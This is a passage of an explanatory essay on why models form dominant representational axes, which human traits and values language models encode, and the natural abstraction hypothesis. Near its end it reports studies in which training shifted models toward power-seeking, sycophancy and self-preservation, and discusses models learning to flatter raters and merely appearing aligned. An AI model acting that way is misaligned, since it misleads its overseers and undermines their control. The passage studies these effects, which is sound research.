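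In the 2018 paper, a network learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It first separates animals from plants, because that distinction accounts for more of the facts, and later separates the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Partway through training, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises before falling again. The estimate rises because the network represents the salmon as a typical animal at that stage, and one of the two animals flies. By the same logic, a half-trained model of Congress would predict that Dennis Kucinich votes with other Democrats on abortion.

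Broad categories do not always have the largest axes. Saxe and colleagues show that if mid-level categories differ enough from one another, they can have larger singular values than the broad categories above them. In politics, this could happen if two factions of one party disagreed on more questions than the parties did.

These results concern linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. In the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network followed nearly the same learning curves on one task, but Saxe and colleagues caution that the match probably depends on the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that nonlinear networks, unlike linear ones, also give more variance to features that are easier to compute.

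Still, representations of real words show the same order from broad to fine. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words occur together more often when they are close in a hierarchy of categories, as "tree" and "plant" are. They prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the largest axis separates only general words from specific ones. The next axis divides the hierarchy at its broadest split, and later axes divide it more finely.

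For a tree of seven words, from "organism" down to "bird" and "fish", Nava and Wyart fitted the strength of co-occurrence at distance d as 1.967 × exp(−1.235d). With this curve, the axis that separates plants from animals has a size of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the one that separates birds from fish. The axis that separates flowers from trees also has a size of 1.8, so the rotation problem applies and a real analysis may mix it with the bird and fish axis. Nava and Wyart found the predicted order both in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. They tested taxonomies of nouns, so it remains open whether descriptions of people follow the same pattern.

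### Why concepts become directions

The size of an axis is a separate question from why a concept such as gender should correspond to a single direction at all. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace this to the way a language model calculates probabilities. The probability of a word y after a context x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's final list of numbers for the context and g(y) is its list for the word. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is therefore

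f(x) · [g(king) − g(queen)]

Suppose the context doesn't reveal anyone's gender, and the ratio of men to women is the same among monarchs as among people in general. Then this dot product must equal f(x) · [g(man) − g(woman)]. If that holds for every such context, the steps from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man" can differ only in directions orthogonal to f(x) for all of these contexts.

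Real text rarely meets this condition, since most monarchs in history books are men. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument, about contexts that settle the question, such as a sentence that makes clear the monarch is a woman. The probability of "king" should then be close to zero. Bringing it to exactly zero would take an infinitely large dot product, so training keeps pushing the two words apart. For a simplified problem with fixed context representations, they prove that gradient descent gradually makes all the steps for one concept point in the same direction.

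In simulations with three to seven invented concepts, the steps for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also examined 27 concepts in Llama 2. Steps for the same concept were partly aligned, though less than in the simulations, and steps for different concepts were nearly at right angles.

These arguments concern the direction of each step, not how much variance lies along it. Even a concept that matters in only one sentence out of a million can have a direction. The arguments therefore help explain why linear probes work so often, but they don't imply that the directions the probes find are dominant axes.

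Newer theory explains why the alignment usually stays incomplete. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. They compare the step from circle to square among red shapes with the same step among blue ones. Part of the difference between a circle and a square is the same for both colors, and part reverses when the color changes. Let ν be the variance of the reversing part divided by that of the shared part. In a linear network with two layers, the cosine similarity between the two steps at the end of training is

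(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ describes the inputs and ν₂ describes the answers that the network learns to give. If both are 0.25, the similarity is 0.6. If either is zero, the steps become exactly parallel.

Lower similarity can make a probe less accurate on new kinds of input. If a shape probe trained on red shapes would misclassify 2.3% of blue ones when the two steps are parallel, it would misclassify 11.5% at a similarity of 0.6, with everything else unchanged. A political probe could lose accuracy in the same way if the difference between liberal and conservative writing about taxes only partly matches the difference in writing about abortion. Yang and colleagues also prove that the curved functions between layers weaken the alignment, and they improved probes' performance on new kinds of input in Gemma 4 by removing those functions. Lee and colleagues conclude from their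 survey that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, the place within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

### Good compression without a few causes

Even a very large axis can have several causes. Udell and Townsend concluded from their proof about smooth functions that a large table can be compressed well no matter how many hidden properties determine its entries, but this conclusion needs to be corrected.

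Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, shows that the proof is correct but does not support such a broad claim. The proof's constants grow at least as fast as mᵐ, where m is the number of hidden properties, and mᵐ is already 10 billion for m = 10. He does prove that the number of properties is irrelevant for some narrower classes of function. These include functions of a dot product and functions of the distance between two points, such as the utility that NOMINATE gives each legislator for each outcome.

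Even in these cases, the number of axes may be low only compared with the size of the table. Budzinskiy's bound is 21,713 axes for a 100,000-by-100,000 table of dot products, when every list has a length of at most 1 and the allowed error is 0.1. A bound that high can't explain why one axis accounts for most votes in Congress.

The result of Udell and Townsend's numerical example also depends on whether the analyst subtracts the average first. They gave each row and column 1,000 random hidden properties, which serve as the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and set each cell to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the row's point and the column's point. Random points in so many dimensions are almost all the same distance apart, so nearly every cell is close to 0.135, with a typical deviation of only about 0.009. One axis on which all rows score alike therefore gives a good approximation.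 If the analyst subtracts the average first, as Koren's team did with film ratings, the remaining variation comes from 1,000 properties of about equal importance.

### One general factor from many separate causes

An older argument poses a greater problem for treating an axis as a cause. Spearman observed a regular pattern in the correlations between mental tests and argued that only a general ability could produce it. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) reproduced the pattern with dice.

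A smaller version uses four tests. A person's score on each test is the sum of three dice, and some dice count toward more than one test. The table shows two ways of assigning dice to tests.

| Test | Overlapping causes | One general cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dice 1, 2, 3 | Dice 1, 2, 3 |
| B | Dice 1, 4, 5 | Dice 1, 4, 5 |
| C | Dice 2, 4, 6 | Dice 1, 6, 7 |
| D | Dice 3, 5, 6 | Dice 1, 8, 9 |

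The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their dice counts. In both arrangements, every pair of tests shares exactly one die, so every correlation is 1/√(3 × 3), or 1/3. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, which is half the total variation of 4, and the other three eigenvalues are 2/3 each.

With one general cause, the first axis is the best available measure of die 1. With overlapping causes, no die affects more than two of the four tests, and the first axis measures the total of all six dice. Both arrangements produce identical correlations, so it is impossible to tell from the correlations which one produced the scores. One number per person is equally useful for predicting the scores in either case.

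Thomson's own arrangement had ten tests and 145 dice. Of the dice, 109 counted toward one test each and 36 toward several, but none toward more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. He then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which required certain correlations to be close to 1. These averaged 1.04 (corrections for chance can push them above 1). Thomson added that this did not disprove general ability and showed only that Spearman's calculations could not establish it.

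Spearman's defenders object to Thomson's later theory, in which each test draws at random on a large stock of small mental components and every component can contribute to any test. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that anything able to help with every test is already a piece of general ability, so the theory assumes the general ability it claims not to need. The objection is persuasive against that theory, but it does not apply to Thomson's 1916 dice, because none of them could affect more than half the tests. That arrangement was far from random, though, because Thomson designed it to imitate the pattern.

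The dispute continues in intelligence research, where the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. That article distinguishes between treating the factor as a cause of the scores and as a consequence of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that on the view that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes, the correlations would vanish if each test measured only one process, though such tests appear impossible to make.

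A legislator's votes could fit either arrangement. The first axis in congressional voting might reflect one underlying outlook, or it might reflect the overlapping influences of donors, churches, unions, local industries and party leaders, each of which affects some roll calls.

### When a trait fails to dominate

A trait can influence behavior and still be missing from the largest axes. Most often, this happens because something else affects more of the choices and nobody has removed it, as with popularity in recommenders and subject matter in people's posts. The scale of the data also matters unless the analyst gives every column equal variance. In a table of zeros and ones, a page that half of users like has a variance of 0.25, while a page that 1% like has a variance of about 0.01. A trait that shows mainly in unusual tastes is then unlikely to produce a large axis.

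The people in the table may also be too alike. Extraversion could not vary much among forum users who were mostly introverts. The relevant choices may also never come up, as when agenda control keeps questions that divide a party from reaching a vote.

A trait can also merge with another. Suppose economic and social views affect separate sets of bills and would each produce an axis of size 10 if they were independent. If the two sets of views correlate at 0.6 among legislators, the axes become roughly 10 × (1 + 0.6) = 16 and 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. The larger axis runs from liberal to conservative on both sets of bills. The smaller axis separates people whose economic and social views don't match, and neither axis measures economic views alone.

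Finally, the same trait may have opposite effects in different settings. If anxious people post more than others in one forum and less in another, the two effects partly cancel in a model that gives each person a single position. In Yang and colleagues' theory, this is the reversing part of a difference.

### Telling a trait from an artifact

The size of an axis doesn't establish what it measures, so researchers need evidence from outside the table they used to find it. One way to get it is to test the axis on new items. Andreou and Sirivianos, for example, tested the second Community Notes axis on subjects they had left out when estimating it. Such a test can show that an axis doesn't just reflect near-duplicate questions or one passing topic.

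But it does not rule out overlapping causes. In the first arrangement of dice, a fifth test that counts dice 1 and 6 and one new die shares one die with each of the other four tests, so it correlates with each at 1/3, as we would expect from a general factor.

New populations are more informative. In a group of people for whom die 1 always landed on four, all the correlations between tests would disappear if that die were the general cause. If the causes overlapped instead, the correlation between A and B would fall to zero, the one between A and C would rise to 0.41, and the one between C and D would stay at 1/3. Real populations differ in many ways at once, so the results are less tidy. Still, the same rating model ordered Argentine contributors mainly by their attitude to elites, which shows that its axis is not inherently left–right position.

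Later behavior can show whether an axis captures something lasting. The first axis in Congress did, since senators' positions on it, estimated from votes two years earlier, predicted the Bork vote. Scores on the Facebook language factor marked by "paste this" were less stable, which is one reason to doubt that it reflects a trait. Stability alone doesn't identify the cause, because a senator's party and state are also likely to be the same two years later.

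The most direct evidence comes from changing the supposed cause. Turning die 1 to a six tends to raise all four scores if they share one general cause, but only A and B if the causes overlap. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by steering it, which means moving its activations along one direction. If this changes the model's answers on many unrelated issues, the model probably uses that direction for all of them. The results are often uneven. For example, steering with Kim and colleagues' political direction worked well on immigration but poorly on trust in science.

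Steering changes only the model, so it can't show that a trait causes the behavior of the people the model learned to predict. To study causes in people, researchers usually have to rely on historical changes. The Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties, is a rare example. The missing pattern in its votes suggests that parties help create the axis, although secession and war had also changed much else.

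## Which human traits and values later models are likely to represent

If broad influences produce large axes, later models should strongly represent traits that affect many recorded acts, vary widely among people, and still improve predictions once the model has taken the context into account. Suppose conservatives use the word "taxpayers" three times as often as liberals overall, but only 1.2 times as often in articles about the budget. The log probabilities for the two groups then differ by log 3, or 1.10, when the subject is unknown, but only by log 1.2, or 0.18, when it is clearly the budget, so political leaning adds much less to the prediction.

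The table ranks seven human traits and values that models trained on ordinary web text may represent. The order is a judgment based on the earlier cases, which used different models and measures.

| Rank | Candidate | Reason to expect a large axis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good or bad | Most texts praise or criticize something | Topic and word frequency matter more |
| 2 | Country | Affects spelling, prices, laws and customs | The language often gives it away |
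| 3 | Expertise | Affects vocabulary and precision throughout a text | Overlaps with the subject |
| 4 | Warmth | Affects how people treat and describe each other | Matters little in manuals and reports |
| 5 | Age | Affects slang, interests and stage of life | Adults of different ages often write alike |
| 6 | Gender | Gives hundreds of weak hints | Gives few strong ones |
| 7 | Political side | Affects nearly everything in political text | Most text isn't political |

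In a model trained mainly on political text, political side would move to the top.

### Country, age, gender and expertise

Chat histories provide a partial check. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model guessed users' traits after researchers removed everything the users said outright about themselves. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model's guesses are right with the share of each group it finds (1 is perfect).

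| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Language model | Median share of messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

The model closed 81% of the gap between the simplest guess and a perfect score for country, 50% for gender and 36% for age. Country scored highest, as predicted, but gender scored higher than age. Age may have scored lower partly because it has more categories, though the model also needed far more text to predict it.

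Gender was also the trait inferred most accurately from data that people did not write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini inferred people's gender from the advertisements they had been shown with 76% accuracy, employment with 53%, education with 51% and age bracket with 41%. Always guessing the most common age bracket would be right 21% of the time. Advertisers often choose their audience by age and gender, so some of this information may come from labels an advertising platform had already assigned.

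The evidence for expertise is weaker. In 2024, researchers trained linear probes on Llama 2 that identified users' age, gender, education and economic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only counts of words and letter sequences reached 92 to 98% on the same conversations. The users were role-played, and their wording revealed the traits, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that Llama 2 had formed a representation of its user.

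Traits are harder to detect in real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers, and Gemma's probe for education did not beat them on one of the two datasets. Education is a poor stand-in for expertise, since a professor may ask a chatbot for a soup recipe, but the result is still evidence against ranking expertise third.

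All these studies used labels or asked for a named trait, so they can support a ranking of axes by size only indirectly.

### Values inside language models

Values should form axes too if they affect what people praise, fear and recommend. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, such as benevolence, achievement, tradition and security. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides.

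Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for this circle in Qwen 2.5 7B and other open models. They collected answers to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to prioritize a particular value, and computed a direction from each set, much as one would compute a persona vector. For each value, they then extracted the axis that the instructed and uninstructed directions shared.

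The first two principal components of the ten axes explained 72.5% of their variance, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated axes. The layout of the axes roughly matched Schwartz's four broad groups of values and, less closely, the full circle. Directions found in English also steered the model's answers to a values questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. A few broad contrasts therefore organize these values inside the model. But the researchers chose the ten values, so the 72.5% measures how the values relate to each other, not how large their axes are compared with those for topic or style.

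Political scientists commonly reduce answers to the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since the 1980s, to two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three open models everyday situations set in 75 countries and averaged each model's activations for each country. For the 43 of those countries in the survey, distances between these averages correlated with distances between the countries' surveyed values at 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen. These correlations are modest, and may come partly from shared language or geography.

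Models' answers match the survey better when the prompt names a country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would answer ten of the survey's questions, then placed the answers on a map of the two dimensions. The average country lies 0.40 units from the map's center. The models' placements were off by an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units when the prompt named the country, and 0.49 to 0.62 when it named none.

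### Voters rebuilt from their demographics

The ranking treats political side and age as separate candidates, but a good predictor should also learn how such traits go together. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, tested this with 3,880 people from a Czech survey. They wrote a short description of each person with ten facts, including age, education, region, income and interest in politics. From each description, four OpenAI models estimated the probability that the person had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election, and for which party.

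Adding up the probabilities gave national vote shares that were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party with the best models, similar to late opinion polls. This accuracy is less impressive because the models were trained on text about this election. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4.1 for the election result, it came within 0.5 points.

The variation in predictions from person to person is more informative. When GPT-4o predicted a higher probability that someone would vote for the center-right coalition SPOLU, it also tended to predict a higher probability for the Pirates and Mayors (a correlation of 0.76). The same was true of the populist party ANO and the far-right SPD (0.65), while the probabilities for ANO and the Pirates and Mayors were negatively correlated (−0.81). Some negative correlation is unavoidable because each person's probabilities must add up to 1, but that can't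 explain the positive correlations. The two blocs match real voting patterns and documented movements of voters between parties.

Education and age affected the predictions most in all four models, which supports including both among the broad traits. Neruda and colleagues stress that elections are an easy case because thousands of articles explain who votes for whom. They suggest testing whether models can also reproduce the distribution of personality traits or trust in institutions, which people discuss much less.

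### What the largest axes will probably leave out

A value that 1% of writers hold, and that shows in one of every thousand sentences they write, affects one sentence in 100,000. Even if a model can represent it, other differences will produce much larger axes. The same is likely true of small religious groups' obligations, of customs people follow without discussing them, and of values that lead people to write less, such as modesty and privacy. A probe might still detect some of these values if a researcher knew to look for them.

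The errors in Daryani's study suggest two further gaps. First, four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia (Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). Second, the survey year that best matched a model's answers was, averaged over countries, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest survey. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68% of the change, and naming the year in the prompt didn't help. This may be because text from earlier decades in the training data outweighs recent text about a change. A model could then have an accurate axis for traditional and secular values but place a fast-changing country at the wrong point on it.

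### Larger models

The theory of linear networks implies that a model with more capacity keeps its large axes and adds smaller ones. Larger language models should therefore represent more traits and distinguish people more finely, without necessarily changing the order of the largest axes.

Several results fit this. In the Czech study, the smaller models' predictions stayed closer to the population average, while the larger models distinguished more between profiles. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a political test as 200,000 different personas. A small Qwen 2.5 model's answers covered 14% of the possible political positions, and the 72-billion-parameter version's covered 37%. Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger models' political positions also differed between more pairs of languages.

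*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and willingness to endorse limits on human rights within the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. These studies all measure models' answers, so they don't show why a larger model may cover more positions. It may represent more of them, or it may be better at following an instruction to play someone.

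### Representing a value and holding it

A model represents a value if its activations carry information that helps predict the behavior of people who have that value. It holds the value, in the sense used here, if the value guides its own choices across many situations. A model can represent a value without holding it, just as a generous novelist can write a convincing miser.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, first released in 2025 and since updated, shows how hard it is to measure where models fall on the second political axis. The study had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from 2007 onward as if they were members of the House. It then used W-NOMINATE, a relative of the method behind DW-NOMINATE, to place 42 of the models among 1,327 real legislators. On the first axis, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. The study also describes them as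 liberal on the second axis, which is related to civil rights, but it is inconsistent about which end of that axis is liberal.

The results were different when the models answered 46 survey questions as ordinary voters. Every model was on the Democratic side, and several were further left than the average strong Democrat. The first principal component of the answers from 60,000 real voters and the models explained 32% of the variation, so political side is a dominant axis when all the questions are political. Some models with moderate overall scores also took strong positions on individual issues. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The researchers therefore call the results "role-conditioned" patterns and make no claim about what the models believe.

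They also compared three models before and after post-training. On a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, most of the base models scored near the center. Post-training moved all three left by 1.0 to 3.4 points on the 2022 survey, to near the average strong Democrat, and made their answers more consistent. A base model has to predict writers on both sides, so it needs to represent both. Post-training apparently changes which side's answers the model gives by default.

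That default is narrow. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's values. The models formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range, and newer generations clustered more tightly than older ones. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. About half of 21 representative models also varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This last comparison is weaker evidence, because one person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a nation. It is more surprising that models from many companies ended up in similar places, since they can all write in the voices of very different people.

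Models' positions on political tests are also easy to shift. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all affected most models' economic scores. It found no hidden ideology behind the answers.

Arif and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a model can represent a value without using it to answer. They asked models questions such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present, where the documented custom is to put it aside and open it later. When the prompt named only the country, 58% of Llama's answers, 63% of Gemma's and 75% of Qwen's followed that country's documented custom. When the prompt also claimed that the custom was the opposite, these figures fell to 18%, 16% and 43%.

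The models still had the information. When Arif and colleagues prevented Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false claim while they wrote their answers, Llama's share of correct answers returned to 58% and Gemma's to 67%, almost the same as when the prompt contained no claim. The experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can override what these models represent. It doesn't show that they are insensitive to culture, because following what a user says about a country is often reasonable. Training on examples with false claims raised the share of correct answers to between 85% and 93%, including for countries left out of the training.

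### Traits that move together in training

Developers can train a model to act on a value, but this usually changes other traits too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured this for 24 traits, including honesty, power-seeking and care for animals. They strengthened one trait at a time in up to four ways: an instruction, eight example answers in the prompt, training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Another model then scored the result on all 24 traits. Other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one.

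The researchers next made a table for each of three models, with a row for each altered version (73 to 89 per model) and a column for each of 19 traits. In a factor analysis, three factors together explained about half the variance. A trait's loading, from −1 to 1, shows how closely it follows a factor.

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), appetite for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
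| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Hunter and colleagues checked whether the factors were the same in each model using Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity between two lists of loadings. Psychologists usually treat 0.85 or more as a sign that two factors are the same. Every factor reached at least 0.92 in every model, while coefficients from random data exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time.

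The second factor resembles warmth, which supports giving warmth a high rank. However, two of the three models are the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so the replication is less broad than it seems. The researchers also chose the traits, and several in the first factor overlap, which enlarges that factor much as near-synonyms enlarge a personality factor. All the models learned from the same example answers, and an answer written to sound narcissistic may also sound power-hungry, so some of the pattern could come from the examples.

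Human psychology only roughly predicted these side effects. Correlations between traits in people had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the effects of training on examples, whereas the three models' effects correlated with one another at about 0.69. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. A developer can't assume that strengthening a good trait in a model will also strengthen the traits that accompany it in people.

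### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that some human concepts are likely to appear in almost any good predictor. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he writes that most details of a physical system have no predictable effect on anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters at a distance. The hypothesis is that these summaries correspond to the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learning system will find the same ones.

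Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* applies the idea to values. It begins with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could easily point to them. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet real neural networks often represent "tree" with a single unit or direction. Wentworth argues that they have too little capacity to track every leaf, so they keep the summary that helps with the most predictions. "Human" should be a similar summary, and people's values should be part of it, as a branching pattern is part of a tree. Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple way.

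This is close to the explanation for large axes, in which a hidden variable that affects many observations is worth keeping. The hypothesis also predicts that different systems will find the same variables. Models from three companies have similar first components of role space, which fits this prediction, but those models learned from much of the same text. Agreement between systems with very different training data would be stronger evidence. The same Community Notes equation produced different political divisions in the United States and Argentina, which is a reason to doubt the prediction.

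A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Several sets of concepts may predict equally well, just as competing scientific schools describe the same phenomenon differently. The rotation problem is an exact example. If abstractions are useful but not unique, a model may still represent human values, but they will be harder to find.

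Wentworth also claimed more narrowly in 2021 that the shared concepts are the things people care about, or "inputs to human values". A model could have clear concepts of children, pain and home without any simple representation of how much each should matter. Theoretical work continues, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists *Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, among the results. It estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full time.

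### Approval, goodness and action

Even a perfect model of what people approve of would not be a model of what is good. Someone would still have to decide whose approval counts and whether those people might be mistaken. To predict a speech defending slavery, for example, a language model has to represent the speaker's approval of slavery. Which political side a language model represents as closer to "good" already depends on the persona it is playing.

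*Alignment By Default* discusses a related problem with training on human feedback. Suppose raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one 100 times and choose the honest one 95 times. A system that represents honesty can predict 95 of the choices, but one that represents the raters' weakness for flattery can predict all 100. More data of this kind therefore favors the system that models the raters.

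Noisy data might hide the difference. If careless clicking reverses 20% of the choices at random, the expected scores become 77 and 80, which are hard to tell apart in a small sample. The system might then rely on a concept of honesty it has already learned from text. Wentworth hopes for this outcome but points out that the data must be good enough to lead the system to human values and poor enough to conceal how the raters actually choose. There may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

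Wentworth gives a 10 to 20% chance that later training will make a system act on a simple representation of human values if one exists, and about a 10% chance overall that the representation will exist and the system will act on it. The main danger is that developers will select systems that appear to behave well, whether or not they do. Researchers could instead look for the representation and build it into a system's goals, but Wentworth warns that they might not recognize it, because it is unclear what kind of object a representation of human values would be.
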